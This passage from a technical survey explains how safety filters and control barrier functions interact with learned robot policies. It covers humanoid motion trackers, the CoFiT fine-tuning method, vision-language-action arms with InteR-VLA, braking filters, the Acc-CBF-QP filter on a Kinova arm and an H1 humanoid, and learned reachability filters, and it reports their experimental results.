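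CBF-RL compared two policies in simulation with and without the barrier. The walking error in the last two rows is the sum of the speed error (m/s) and the turning-rate error (rad/s).

| Test | Without barrier | With barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed error, 10 kg on each arm | 0.242 m/s | 0.210 m/s |
| Sideways speed error, 10 kg on each arm | 0.257 m/s | 0.142 m/s |
| Capture point's worst distance outside the feet after a push | 25.1 cm | 16.2 cm |
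| Largest push survived in every direction | 110 N | 130 N |
| Walking error, forces of up to 20 N on each wrist | 0.543 | 0.752 |
| Walking error, forces of up to 40 N on each wrist | 0.839 | 0.948 |

The barrier improved balance and made the robot follow commands more closely while it carried a steady load. When varying forces pulled at its wrists as it walked, it followed commands less closely, with errors 38% higher at the smaller force and 13% higher at the larger one. Dang and colleagues suggest that it may help to let the robot stray from its commanded motion to stay upright. They trained each policy only once, so some of the differences, in either direction, may be due to chance.

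The real robot used a third policy that learned to imitate two specialist policies, one trained with the barrier and the other for holding large objects against the body. At a fixed load for each task, the robot completed five of six trials with a cart and four of four with each of the other loads (a handheld load, a small fridge and a canister). The best rival controllers completed three of six with the cart, four of four with the handheld load, two of four with the fridge and none with the canister. Four successes in four attempts are compatible with a failure rate of about 50%. The researchers didn't test a version without the barrier on the real robot, so these trials can't show how much the barrier contributed.

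The larger walking errors in simulation are a kind of conservativeness that remains after the filter is removed. With a runtime filter, an engineer could raise the barrier gain for light loads and lower it for heavy ones. In HULK, the trade-off between balance and accuracy is part of the trained network, so changing it requires retraining the policy.

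## Humanoid motion trackers and robot arms: adapting a pretrained policy to its filter

CBF-RL and HULK train a policy together with its barrier, which works only if the designers know the constraint in advance. A humanoid in a kitchen will meet tables, kettles and people that its training did not include. Many humanoids run a *motion tracker*, a network that takes a reference motion from a human operator or a planning program and computes joint commands that make the robot follow it without falling. Engineers train a tracker on a large library of human movement and then use it for many tasks, so training a new one for every obstacle would be impractical. They can instead put a filter around the trained tracker and, if the two work badly together, *fine-tune* the tracker, or train it further.

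The humanoid experiments below use two motion trackers. The tracker in *TWIST2* (2025) lets a person wearing a virtual-reality headset control the robot's whole body. The tracker in *SONIC* (2025) learned from a motion-capture collection whose public part contains 142,220 sequences from 522 people.

*Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (Morton, Mohnot and Pavone, 2026) presents a barrier filter that works with both trackers unmodified. It can correct the reference motion, the tracker's joint commands, or both. The filter weights its changes to protect the contact forces at the feet, the motion of the hands and the robot's posture, whereas one that picks the nearest joint commands may disturb the feet to protect a hand. In simulation, filtering only the joint commands cut the share of time TWIST2 hit its own body from 37.6% to 0.35%. In a test where the hand chopped down at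 a table, the violation time fell from 20.6% to 0.28%.

Morton and colleagues didn't measure how much the filter disturbed the rest of the motion. They warn that corrected joint commands can take a tracker into situations that weren't in its training, and propose fine-tuning as the next step.

### Three mismatches between a tracker and its filter

Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026) took that step in *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*. They attribute the poor cooperation to mismatches in dynamics, objective and information. Suppose a humanoid has to reach across a table for a cup, but somebody has put a kettle in the path of its reference motion.

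The *dynamics mismatch* is the difference between what a command did in training and what it does under the filter. The tracker learned that a certain shoulder command moves the hand 10 centimetres forward, and that it should shift the hips back to balance that reach. The filter lets the hand move only 4 centimetres. The hips still shift far enough to balance a 10-centimetre reach, so the robot begins to tip backwards and the tracker has to recover from an unexpected disturbance.

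The *objective mismatch* is that the tracker's reward depends on staying close to the reference, not on whether the filter would pass its proposals. The tracker therefore keeps pushing the hand towards the kettle while the filter keeps holding it back. Because of action aliasing, a violent push can earn exactly as much reward as a gentle one.

The *information mismatch* arises because the tracker's inputs describe only its own body and the reference motion. Until the filter intervenes, these inputs are the same whether or not the kettle is there, so the tracker has to output the same commands in both cases, even though the right commands differ.

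All three cause mismatch loss. They would remain even under a perfect filter, which would also have to shorten the reach to the kettle.

### What CoFiT adds to the tracker

Mohnot and colleagues' method, Constrained Filter-aware Tuning (CoFiT), fine-tunes the tracker with the filter in the loop and changes both the tracker's inputs and its reward.

The filter already calculates a barrier condition, a·u ≥ b, for every obstacle. CoFiT gives the tracker four quantities from the constraint with the smallest barrier value h: h itself, its rate of change, the direction a and the limit b. The tracker also receives a short history of these quantities and of the filter's recent corrections. It can learn from these histories how the filter changes the effect of its commands, much as it already infers properties of its body from how the body responded to earlier commands.

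The new reward is

r = r_native + λ_c r_c + λ_r r_r + λ_s r_s,

where r_native is the tracker's original reward and the λs are weights. As in the CBF-RL reward, r_c penalises the size of the correction and r_r penalises a proposal that violates the barrier condition. The last term, r_s, penalises *slack*. When no command meets every condition, the filter lets the robot miss a condition by some amount, and this amount is the slack. The robot can therefore hit an obstacle with the filter running, so a badly matched tracker can cost safety as well as performance.

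Mohnot and colleagues chose this design after comparing 29 versions, each with three training runs, in simulated scenes with spheres close to the robot's path. Giving the tracker only the direction a or only the limit b worked no better than giving it no constraint information, but giving it both greatly reduced violations during training. In the pillar example, a policy can't use a limit of −0.5 without knowing which direction it applies to, and the direction is little help without the limit. The value of h and its rate of change also helped on their own, and giving the tracker all four worked best.

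The four facts worked better than even the exact positions of all the obstacles, probably because a tracker given the positions would still have to learn how the filter turns them into limits on its joint commands. Describing only the nearest constraint did as well as any alternative and was simpler. Two methods that blended all the constraints, attention and softmax pooling, gave the highest violation rates during training.

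The correction penalty produced most of the benefit from the new reward, and the penalty on violated conditions added some more. A third penalty made little difference, whether it was on slack, on actual violations or on an intermediate form of the barrier condition. Mohnot and colleagues chose the slack penalty because only slack measures what the filter's solver did, and they say other designers might reasonably choose differently.

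The sphere tests compared the complete CoFiT method with the same amount of extra training done without a filter. With the filter on during testing for both policies, CoFiT reduced the time in violation from 5.25% to 0.58% and the typical correction from 0.372 to 0.173 radians. The average distance of the tracked body parts from the reference rose from 5.30 to 6.25 centimetres.

### Household scenes with the filter on

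The main simulations used generated motions for household tasks, with boxes, spheres, capsules and kitchen furniture as obstacles. Mohnot and colleagues worked out the space the robot's body would sweep through and placed the obstacles relative to it. Some obstacles overlapped the reference motion, so the tracker had to deviate from that motion to stay safe.

They kept these departures small because the reference could not change during a run, and a barrier filter accounts only for the present moment. Morton and colleagues illustrate that limit with a humanoid walking under a bar at head height. The robot can crouch forwards, which works, or bend backwards, which makes it unstable, and the barrier condition alone doesn't determine which it does.

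The table compares five kinds of further training. "Filter only" puts the filter in the training loop and changes nothing else. "Penalties" and "constraint information" each add a different half of CoFiT to the filter-only setup. The filter was on in every test. Each correction is a single number that combines the filter's changes at all the joints.

| Tracker and training | Time in violation | Typical correction | Tracking error |
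|---|---|---|---|
| TWIST2, no filter | 23.75% | 0.857 rad | 4.08 cm |
| TWIST2, filter only | 19.31% | 0.458 rad | 3.77 cm |
| TWIST2, penalties | 15.48% | 0.343 rad | 5.45 cm |
| TWIST2, constraint information | 5.01% | 0.251 rad | 3.54 cm |
| TWIST2, CoFiT | 1.71% | 0.188 rad | 4.33 cm |
| SONIC, no filter | 20.45% | 1.202 rad | 7.11 cm |
| SONIC, filter only | 14.20% | 0.517 rad | 12.63 cm |
| SONIC, penalties | 13.38% | 0.495 rad | 13.57 cm |
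| SONIC, constraint information | 12.40% | 0.405 rad | 12.53 cm |
| SONIC, CoFiT | 11.27% | 0.369 rad | 13.07 cm |

For TWIST2, training under the filter alone nearly halved the corrections but reduced violation time by less than a fifth. The tracker had trained extensively with the filter but lacked the information to predict when it would act. Adding the constraint information, without changing the reward, cut violations by another 74%. It also reduced corrections, although the reward didn't penalise them. This tracker followed the reference more closely than the one trained without a filter, so avoiding these obstacles didn't make tracking less accurate.

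Penalties without information reduced violations to 15.48%, but raised tracking error to 5.45 centimetres, the highest of the five. Here the training itself made the policy conservative, probably because a tracker that loses reward for corrections it can't foresee has to be careful everywhere, including places with no obstacle.

SONIC benefited less from the information. Training under the filter alone accounted for about two-thirds of its total fall in violations and more than 90% of its rise in tracking error. Mohnot and colleagues suspect this is because SONIC doesn't receive its position in the room, while their version of TWIST2 does. If the filter pushes SONIC 10 centimetres sideways, SONIC may continue the motion 10 centimetres off course. They didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, a tracker needs to be able to get back on course after a correction as well as anticipate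 it.

In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, fine-tuning pretrained driving policies with a filter active also reduced the share of actions the filter changed, from 13.7% to 6.1%.

Even the best tracker, TWIST2 with CoFiT, was not reliably safe. Contacts were much rarer than after training without the filter, but the 95th percentile of the maximum depth inside an obstacle was still 8.3 centimetres, down from 15.6.

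### A G1 reaching past a basketball

Mohnot and colleagues then tested both trackers on a real Unitree G1 performing a fixed reaching motion that a basketball partly blocked. They added a safety buffer of about 4 centimetres to allow for differences between simulation and the real robot, so the filter treated the ball as a sphere 32 centimetres across. Motion-capture cameras supplied the positions of the ball and the robot's pelvis. The filter ran 50 times a second in every trial, and each tracker made ten attempts after CoFiT and ten after the same amount of training without a filter.

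| Tracker and training | Time in violation | Typical correction | Tracking error | Operator stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWIST2, no filter | 46.85% | 1.362 rad | 9.38 cm | 5 of 10 |
| TWIST2, CoFiT | 8.13% | 0.449 rad | 7.55 cm | 0 of 10 |
| SONIC, no filter | 7.64% | 0.801 rad | 5.45 cm | 0 of 10 |
| SONIC, CoFiT | 5.24% | 0.750 rad | 12.17 cm | 0 of 10 |

Operators stopped the robot for thrashing violently in half the attempts with the TWIST2 tracker that had not been adapted to the filter, and in none with the version adapted by CoFiT. Violent thrashing is a far worse outcome than slow or hesitant movement. If both versions had been equally likely to need a stop, a split as uneven as five to none would occur only about 3% of the time. CoFiT also made TWIST2 more accurate, so on this robot, adapting the tracker to the filter improved both safety and performance.

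The trade-off was much less attractive for SONIC. Tracking error more than doubled, while violation time fell by only 2.4 percentage points. Individual trials typically varied by about 3 points, so the fall could be due to chance. An engineer who mainly needs accurate motion might reasonably keep the original SONIC under this filter, although it touched the ball lightly in one illustrated trial.

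The real trials didn't include a tracker trained with the filter alone, so they can't show how much of TWIST2's improvement came from the constraint information or the penalties. The researchers also didn't vary the buffer. A smaller one would have blocked less of the reach and might have reduced the thrashing without fine-tuning, but it would have left less room for error.

### Robot arms that learn from demonstrations

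CoFiT needs a simulator where a policy can practise under the filter and collect rewards. Many policies for robot arms learn by imitation instead. A person guides the arm through a task dozens of times, and the network learns to reproduce what the person did. The largest policies of this kind are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the sponge in the basket", into arm movements.

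*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a barrier filter for such models. A vision-language model identifies the object in the scene most likely to be in the way. A detector then finds that object in the image, and depth cameras supply its shape. The filter encloses the object in one ellipsoid and the robot's hand in another, and keeps the ellipsoids apart.

In 1,600 simulated episodes with added obstacles, the filter raised the average success of the VLA π0.5 from 57.8% to 67.5% without retraining. An unfiltered arm often knocked over an obstacle and then couldn't reach the object it needed. On the longest tasks, though, the filter lowered success from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter can lift the arm to heights that rarely occur in the training data, where the policy behaves erratically and may fail to return to its task.

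An imitation policy is especially vulnerable to this problem because skilled demonstrators make few mistakes. If every demonstration goes straight from the sponge to the basket, the policy has no example of how to continue from a point 20 centimetres to the left of that line.

### Braking without leaving the path

One remedy is a filter that changes the arm's speed but not its route. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) does this with *path-consistent braking*.

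Their policies predict a series of movements at a time, and the filter turns this series into a smooth path. It then repeatedly checks the next stretch of the path, followed by a complete stop, against everywhere a nearby person could move in that time, given limits on human speed and sensor error. If the arm can't reach the person while moving, it continues. Otherwise it brakes along the path, using a stop that the filter verified a moment earlier. The policies receive images and joint positions but no speeds, so their inputs are much the same whether the arm is moving slowly or quickly.

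Römer and colleagues compared this filter, path-consistent braking, with a barrier filter on a real arm that had to sort red blocks into a box while a person picked up green ones. The arm succeeded in 80% of 30 runs with braking and in 43% with the barrier filter. With no filter it finished 77% of runs, but broke the safety rule in every one. In three simulated tasks with a moving obstacle, average success was 70% without a filter, 69% with braking and 4% with the barrier filter. In the recorded paths, the barrier filter often pushed the arm away from the region covered by the demonstrations, and the policy couldn't recover.

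Braking works well when the obstacle will move, such as a person's hand that leaves the table after a few seconds and lets the arm continue. If the obstacle is stationary, such as a milk carton, an arm that can only slow down along its blocked path will wait until time runs out. Römer and colleagues designed their method for moving obstacles and leave fixed ones to future work.

### InteR-VLA: demonstrations that take other routes

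Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *Intervention-Robust VLA*. They let the filter divert the arm and teach the policy to finish the task from wherever the arm ends up. Their method, InteR-VLA, uses the barrier filter from VLSA and changes only the training demonstrations. It needs no simulator and does not use the filter during training.

For each task, they recorded 50 demonstrations of the direct route and then 150 more of one of three kinds:

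- In *direct* demonstrations, the arm again takes the shortest route, with obstacles present but not in the way.
- In *diverse* demonstrations, there are no obstacles, but the operator deliberately takes curved routes or passes to the left or right.
- In *multimodal avoidance* demonstrations, an obstacle blocks the direct route and the operator goes over it or round either side.

Every policy therefore learned from 200 demonstrations, so differences between them can't come from the amount of data.

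Huang and colleagues support this choice with a short proof about how well the training data cover the states that the filtered arm visits. Suppose the filtered arm spends 40% of its time on the direct route and 60% beside it. The direct demonstrations are entirely on the route, while the diverse ones spend half their time on it. The paper measures the distance between two distributions by adding up the differences:

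- direct demonstrations: |1 − 0.4| + |0 − 0.6| = 1.2;
- diverse demonstrations: |0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6| = 0.2.

If 150 of the 200 demonstrations are diverse, the direct route takes up 62.5% of the time in the whole set, and the set's distance from the filtered arm's distribution is 0.45. The proof shows that adding demonstrations always reduces this distance if they are closer to the filtered distribution than the original ones are.

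However, nobody can check that condition while recording the demonstrations, because the states the arm will visit depend on the finished policy, the filter and the obstacles. The proof also treats the filtered distribution as fixed, although retraining the policy changes it. Better coverage doesn't guarantee that the arm completes its task either, so the main evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

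Huang and colleagues tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on a real Franka arm. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket in one task and close a small drawer in the other. An obstacle blocked the direct route in every run. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the arm finished the task without a collision.

| Demonstrations and filter | Sponge, π0.5 | Drawer, π0.5 | Sponge, GR00T | Drawer, GR00T |
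|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, filter off | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct, filter on | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Diverse, filter on | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Multimodal avoidance, filter on | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

Without the filter, the arm hit the obstacle in every run, but π0.5 still completed the sponge task in 30% of runs and the drawer task in 45%. Adding the filter cut both rates to 5%. The filter was the same for all three sets of demonstrations, and the drawer result of 90% shows that the task could be completed with it on, so about 85 points of π0.5's shortfall on that task were mismatch loss.

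The diverse demonstrations gave most of the benefit of the multimodal ones without including any obstacles, so an operator doesn't have to predict what will block the arm. Both InteR-VLA strategies also beat the direct demonstrations by at least 20 percentage points in every setting with obstacles of unfamiliar size, type or position. With two obstacles in the sponge task, or an unfamiliar gooseneck-shaped object in the drawer task, both strategies succeeded in at least 55% of runs, compared with 0% and 5% for the direct demonstrations. Huang and colleagues limited the taller obstacles to 1.3 times the original height so that the arm still had room to pass.

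Further tests with π0.5 indicate that the variety of routes matters more than the number of demonstrations. Success on the sponge task rose as operators used one, two and then three routes around the obstacle, with the total number of demonstrations unchanged. With 50 extra demonstrations instead of 150, the multimodal set still gave 60% success and the diverse set 50%. Some of the skill also carried over between tasks. After training on 100 avoidance demonstrations for the sponge task and 100 direct demonstrations for the drawer task, a policy closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs, compared with 5% for direct demonstrations alone.

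Huang and colleagues argue that path-consistent braking is too restrictive when the arm has to leave its path to finish, but they didn't test the two methods against each other. Huang and colleagues used stationary obstacles and Römer and colleagues used moving ones, so their success rates aren't comparable. Braking needs no new demonstrations, which makes it the easier choice where people are the only likely obstacle.

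Unlike CBF-RL, InteR-VLA doesn't aim to make the filter removable. When Huang and colleagues switched the filter off in the sponge task, the π0.5 policy trained on diverse demonstrations avoided collisions in 80% of runs with familiar obstacles and 50% with unfamiliar ones. The policy trained on multimodal avoidance did so in 65% and 35%, even though its demonstrations showed an operator steering round obstacles. With the filter on, neither policy had a collision.

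## A Kinova arm and an H1 humanoid: a runtime filter with no measured loss

Muraccioli and colleagues put the same filter, Acc-CBF-QP, around an arm policy and a walking policy without retraining either. The arm moved as accurately as before, and the simulated humanoid stayed in operation at least as long. These results show that external filters don't always reduce performance. They are weaker evidence that a filter will be harmless on another robot, because the tests left out several ways a filter can reduce performance.

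### Limits on acceleration

The filter chooses the robot's joint accelerations, because limits on torque, speed and position can all be written as linear conditions on them. For a joint with angle q, speed v and upper limits q_max and v_max, the acceleration a must satisfy

a ≤ λ(v_max − v) and a ≤ (λ²/4ζ²)(q_max − q) − λv.

The first condition is the ordinary barrier condition with speed in place of distance, and λ is its gain. The second makes the joint slow down before it reaches its position limit, and ζ ≥ 1 prevents it from oscillating there. Suppose λ is 20 per second, ζ is 1 and the joint is moving towards its limit at 0.5 rad/s. At 0.1 radians from the limit it may no longer accelerate, and at 0.05 radians it must decelerate by at least 5 rad/s². The condition for self-collision has the same form, with the distance between two body parts in place of the angle.

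*Demonstrating a Control Framework for Physical Human-Robot Interaction Toward Industrial Applications* (Muraccioli, Celerier and colleagues, 2025) describes the arm controller that the filter builds on and explains why λ can't be very large. Some designers set λ to the controller's update rate, here 1,000 per second. An error of 0.01 rad/s in the measured speed then shifts the acceleration limit by 10 rad/s², and the joint chatters. With λ at 20, the same error shifts the limit by 0.2 rad/s².

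### Estimating outside forces

To convert accelerations into motor torques, the filter needs values for the robot's masses and any outside forces. A *momentum observer* estimates those forces from changes in the robot's momentum, much like the disturbance observer that Cheng and colleagues used during training. The estimate includes pushes, contact with the ground and errors in the model.

Model errors were large on the humanoid, a Unitree H1 with 19 joints. The official model's mass was wrong by more than 8 kilograms, over a tenth of the robot's weight, and the researchers could correct it only partly. An unmodelled 8 kilograms sitting 20 centimetres to one side of a joint would add about 16 N·m of torque there. A worst-case filter would have to reserve that much torque at all times, while the observer accounts only for the load it detects.

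When no limit is active, the model and the estimate don't affect the command. The filter uses them to convert the policy's torque into an acceleration and back, so their errors cancel and the filter outputs the original torque. A wrong model can therefore affect performance only by triggering an unnecessary correction or distorting a necessary one.

### Closest in torque or closest in acceleration

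Muraccioli and colleagues tested two ways to choose the allowed command nearest to the policy's, one minimizing the change in torque and the other minimizing the change in acceleration.

Suppose two joints are bringing a hand towards the robot's body, and the collision condition requires their combined acceleration to fall by 5 rad/s². The first joint has an inertia of 2 kg·m² and the second 1 kg·m². The torque version takes most of the reduction from the second joint because it is easier to move. It reduces the accelerations by 1 and 4 rad/s², which changes the torques by 2 and 4 N·m. The acceleration version reduces each acceleration by 2.5 rad/s², which changes the torques by 5 and 2.5 N·m.

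In runs of about a minute on the real H1, the torque version changed the policy's torques by 2.6 N·m on average, all joints combined, and the acceleration version changed them by 12.4 N·m. The acceleration version kept accelerations 14% closer to the policy's than the torque version did in simulation, but less than 1% closer on the real robot. Muraccioli and colleagues attribute the smaller gain on the real robot to the imperfect model, on which the acceleration version relies more heavily.

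### The arm in ordinary use and near a limit

The arm was a Kinova Gen3 with seven joints, running a publicly available reaching policy trained without safety constraints. It moved back and forth between two targets 20 centimetres apart for ten cycles. The researchers measured how far each path deviated from the unfiltered policy's average path, and found no significant difference between the filtered and unfiltered runs.

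Ten cycles could easily miss a small difference. A more informative second test ruled out the filter increasing the deviation by more than 0.5 millimetres, for both versions and whether the arm was moving or holding still. But this motion stayed within the limits, so the result shows that the filter doesn't disturb a policy that already respects them. It doesn't show how accuracy changes when the filter intervenes.

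The researchers then created a conflict by changing the reference posture to which the policy's outputs are added. They replaced the posture used in training with the manufacturer's default. Without the filter, the fourth joint exceeded its limit and the arm shut itself down. With either version of the filter, the arm stayed within its limits and kept running. Even an inaccurate arm would be more useful than one that has shut down, though the paper doesn't report how well the filtered arm reached its targets.

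### Training with constraints as terminations

Muraccioli and colleagues trained the H1's walking policy with *constraints as terminations*, a method from Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*. Instead of ending the run at the first violation, this method removes a fraction δ of the future reward and lets the simulation continue:

δ = the largest value, over all constraints i, of pᵢ × min(cᵢ/cᵢ_max, 1).

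Here cᵢ is the size of the violation, cᵢ_max is a running average of the largest recent violations, and pᵢ is the largest fraction of future reward that constraint i can remove. Suppose a motor exceeds its torque limit by 0.5 N·m, the recent maximum is 2 N·m and pᵢ is 0.25. Then δ is 0.0625, and an expected future reward of 100 points falls by about 6. A larger violation removes more reward, so the policy can learn which direction leads back to safety.

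Chane-Sane and colleagues tested the method on a small four-legged robot with more than 60 constraints. Training that removed all future reward at any violation failed completely, probably because an untrained robot is always violating some constraint. With the graded penalty, the robot learned to walk and exceeded its torque limits only 0.5% of the time in simulation.

They also found that a training-time constraint can be too restrictive. On a real obstacle course, the robot succeeded in 79.4% of attempts when training had enforced walking-style rules, such as keeping the body level, only on flat ground, but in 34.4% when training had enforced them everywhere. Neither policy used a filter, so a badly chosen training constraint can reduce a policy's performance as much as a badly chosen filter can.

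### Violations on the real H1

The H1's training included limits on joint position and torque and a rule against ankle collisions. The filter enforced these constraints and added joint-speed limits and a rule against collisions between other body parts. The table gives violations per second on the real robot.

| Limit | Policy alone | Filter, torque version | Filter, acceleration version |
|---|---|---|---|
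| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Self-collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The torque version reduced violations by 92%, but nearly all of this reduction was in torque-limit violations, which a controller can also prevent by clipping each command. Joint-speed violations fell by about a quarter with one version and rose by about a quarter with the other. The runs lasted a minute, so either change could be due to chance.

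Both versions eliminated all violations in simulation, where the model was accurate. Muraccioli and colleagues think the remaining speed violations are partly due to the observer, which reacts late when a foot hits the ground. In Morton and colleagues' table-chopping test, correcting TWIST2's joint commands similarly almost eliminated violations in simulation, but small ones remained on a real G1 during fast motion.

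The real H1 drifted around even though its commanded velocity was zero. These runs therefore measured safety and the size of the corrections, but not how well the robot walked.

### Survival in simulation

The researchers measured performance by how long a simulated H1 kept going. A run ended when the robot fell, violated a safety limit by more than a small tolerance, or reached 60 seconds. They tested each controller in 200 runs, using the same set of starting conditions for every controller.

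In the first test, the robot had to walk fast on flat ground with a policy trained to leave less room between its ankles. Median survival was 2.59 seconds without the filter, 2.96 seconds with the acceleration version of the filter and 3.10 seconds with the torque version. Clipping the torques did not help. Every unfiltered run ended in a violation, 84% of them at joint limits and the rest in collisions. Every filtered run ended in a fall.

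The gain of up to 20% depends on counting a violation as the end of the run, which is reasonable because a real machine may shut down or break at a violation. When the researchers ignored violations and let the unfiltered robot continue until it fell, it lasted about as long as the filtered robots. The filter therefore neither improved nor worsened the robot's balance, and it kept the robot within its limits. But in the typical run the robot fell within about three seconds, too soon to show whether a filter would slow a robot that was walking well.

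The second test ran the real robot's policy on ground made of randomly tilted boxes. Median survival was 10–11 seconds for every controller, with or without the filter. Statistical tests comparing the filter's versions with one another found no significant differences. The researchers treated a difference of up to 2 seconds, about 20% of the typical run, as unimportant.

The filter could still have caused a loss that this result doesn't show. A joint violation ended 79% of the unfiltered robot's runs, possibly well before it would have fallen. The researchers didn't repeat the version that ignored violations, so nobody knows how long the robot could have stayed upright without the filter. The filter also protected the robot less well here. Only 42–53% of filtered runs ended in a fall and few or none reached 60 seconds, so roughly half must have ended in a violation.

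### Why the loss was small

The filter didn't reduce the arm's performance because the arm's ordinary motion never conflicted with the limits. The arm's policy was trained without safety constraints, so a match between training and filter constraints can't explain this result. On the H1, training with the same position and torque limits as the filter probably helped, since the policy had already learned to stay within them most of the time. Muraccioli and colleagues didn't test an H1 policy trained without those limits, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

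Using an estimate also kept the filter from being too cautious. The filter adds no margin for errors in the estimate, so the researchers prove only input-to-state safety. A margin large enough to cover those errors should reduce the speed violations on the real H1, but it would also make the legs move more slowly. The filter showed no measured loss while still allowing 0.80 violations per second, and a stricter one might cause a measurable loss.

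### When no command meets every limit

The filter never became infeasible on flat ground, but it sometimes did on uneven ground. Muraccioli and colleagues give rates of about 5% for the torque version and 11% for the acceleration version, but don't say what these are percentages of. Their chart marks infeasibility on bars that divide the 200 runs by outcome, so the rates are most likely shares of runs, or about 10 and 22 runs. If they were shares of control steps, a rate of 5% would mean about 200 steps without a solution in a 10-second run at 400 steps per second.

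The researchers tried two fallbacks. *Damping* applies torques that only resist the joints' motion, and *rollback* returns control to the policy with its torques clipped. At least one run reached 60 seconds with rollback and none did with damping, but survival times differed little between the two. Rollback also removes the filter's protection just when several limits conflict.

Damping is a sensible way to stop an arm, but it can't hold a humanoid up, because damping torques only resist motion. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, point out that a humanoid's emergency stop has to keep the robot balanced and works only from some states. They simulate stops from many moments of a task and train a network to predict which would succeed, so the robot can begin to stop while stopping is still safe. Muraccioli and colleagues' fallbacks don't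 check whether a stop would succeed.

The choice of fallback can matter more than the choice of limits. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) simulated an arm carrying a conductive object past a battery, where bringing the object near both terminals could cause a short circuit. They kept the filter's rule and margin the same and changed only the fallback, which is what the filter does after it blocks an action.

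| Response to a refused action | Task success | Runs with a hazard | Steps with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | – |
| Hold still | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Move away from the terminals | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Take an allowed action close to the proposal | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |

Holding still eliminated two-thirds of the successes and was no safer than moving away. An arm that holds still can get stuck, like the delivery robot at the blocked gap. Staying close to the proposal preserved success but kept the object near the danger. In 9.0% of its interventions, this method found no allowed correction and held still.

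A filter can also relax conflicting conditions, as CoFiT's does by allowing slack. *ElastiQP* (Morton, Arrizabalaga and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for each violated condition, equal to a weight times the size of the violation. If the weights are high enough and some command meets every condition, the filter returns the same command as it would if the conditions were strict. If no command meets them all, the filter violates only conflicting conditions, and the weights determine which ones.

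In the 0.3-metre corridor, where the two walls' conditions conflicted, a relaxed filter with equal weights would let the robot drive straight on, violating each condition by 5 cm/s. The robot would get through safely because the original margin was larger than necessary. With a margin that was just sufficient, the same relaxation could let it hit a wall. Muraccioli and colleagues suggest that a future version of their filter could relax the conditions or give position and collision limits priority over torque and speed limits.

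## Filters learned from data and a competitive robot game

The filters around the Kinova arm and the H1 enforced limits that engineers could write as formulas, such as a maximum joint angle. Nobody can write a barrier function for "don't spill the sweets" when a robot arm lifts an open, deformable bag that it sees only through cameras. But anyone can label a photograph by whether it shows sweets on the table. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used such labels to train a filter that predicts when a spill has become unavoidable.

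### Predicting the worst margin still to come

A learned filter starts from a *margin function* ℓ, which is positive in safe states and negative in failed ones. The *safety value* V of a state x is the lowest margin the robot will meet from then on if it does everything it can to avoid failure. It satisfies

V(x) = min{ℓ(x), max over actions a of V(x′)},

where x′ is the state that follows action a.

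For the vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s² in front of a wall, ℓ is the distance to the wall, which is negative beyond it. At 8 m/s the vehicle needs 6.4 metres to stop, so V is 3.6 when the wall is 10 metres away. At 12 m/s it needs 14.4 metres, so V is −4.4 even though ℓ is still 10 metres. The maximal safe set consists of the states where V is at least zero.

The arm needs a *world model*, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers and predicts how each action will change those numbers. A classifier trained on the labelled images supplies ℓ. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains inside the world model, maximising the lowest future margin instead of the return. It produces a fallback policy and a function Q(x, a), the safety value of taking action a in state x and acting as safely as possible afterwards. Like the value-based filter on the Safety Gymnasium car, the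 filter switches to the fallback when a proposed action's Q is too low. The filter reduced safety violations by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered policy trained by imitation.

### Errors on both sides of the boundary

A trained network only approximates V. In *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, Jang and Xiao (2026) distinguish false-unsafe errors, which reduce performance, from false-safe errors, which compromise safety. Suppose the vehicle's network can be wrong by 1 metre in either direction. At 10 metres from the wall, where the true limit is 10 m/s, an underestimate lowers the permitted speed to 9.5 m/s. An overestimate raises it to 10.5 m/s, and the vehicle hits the wall at 3.2 m/s.

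The designer can rule out the crash by raising the threshold from zero to 1 metre. But wherever the network already underestimated the margin by a metre, the filter now leaves 2 metres unused, and the speed limit falls to 8.9 m/s.

Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, saw this trade-off in a simulated car, where higher thresholds increased safety but reduced reward. They then tested the filter on a soft silicone limb that had to stay within 30° of straight. The training simulator's predictions of the bending angle were typically off by about 15°. In theory the right threshold was zero, but the real limb needed a threshold of 90 (in the value function's units), which the researchers call very conservative. They also warn that a filter trained independently of the task can cause deadlock when the two conflict strongly.

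Jang and Xiao try to control the direction of the error instead. They prove that a network can satisfy the equation for V almost everywhere and still overestimate V. Their training rewards the network for classifying more states as safe, but penalises it wherever it breaks an inequality that would keep its estimate at or below the true value. On a simulated car, only their method both recovered about as much of the true safe set as networks trained separately for each scene and almost never collided. Training enforces the inequality only approximately, so the network tends to be cautious but isn't guaranteed to be.

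Slow learning is another source of error. In the usual method, each update passes information about a failure back by one time step, so a fall 50 steps after a push takes many updates to affect the value at the moment of the push. *λ-Reachability* (2026) uses updates that span many steps and reports earlier warnings and fewer false alarms on simulated humanoids.

### LatentCBF: keeping the useful part of an action

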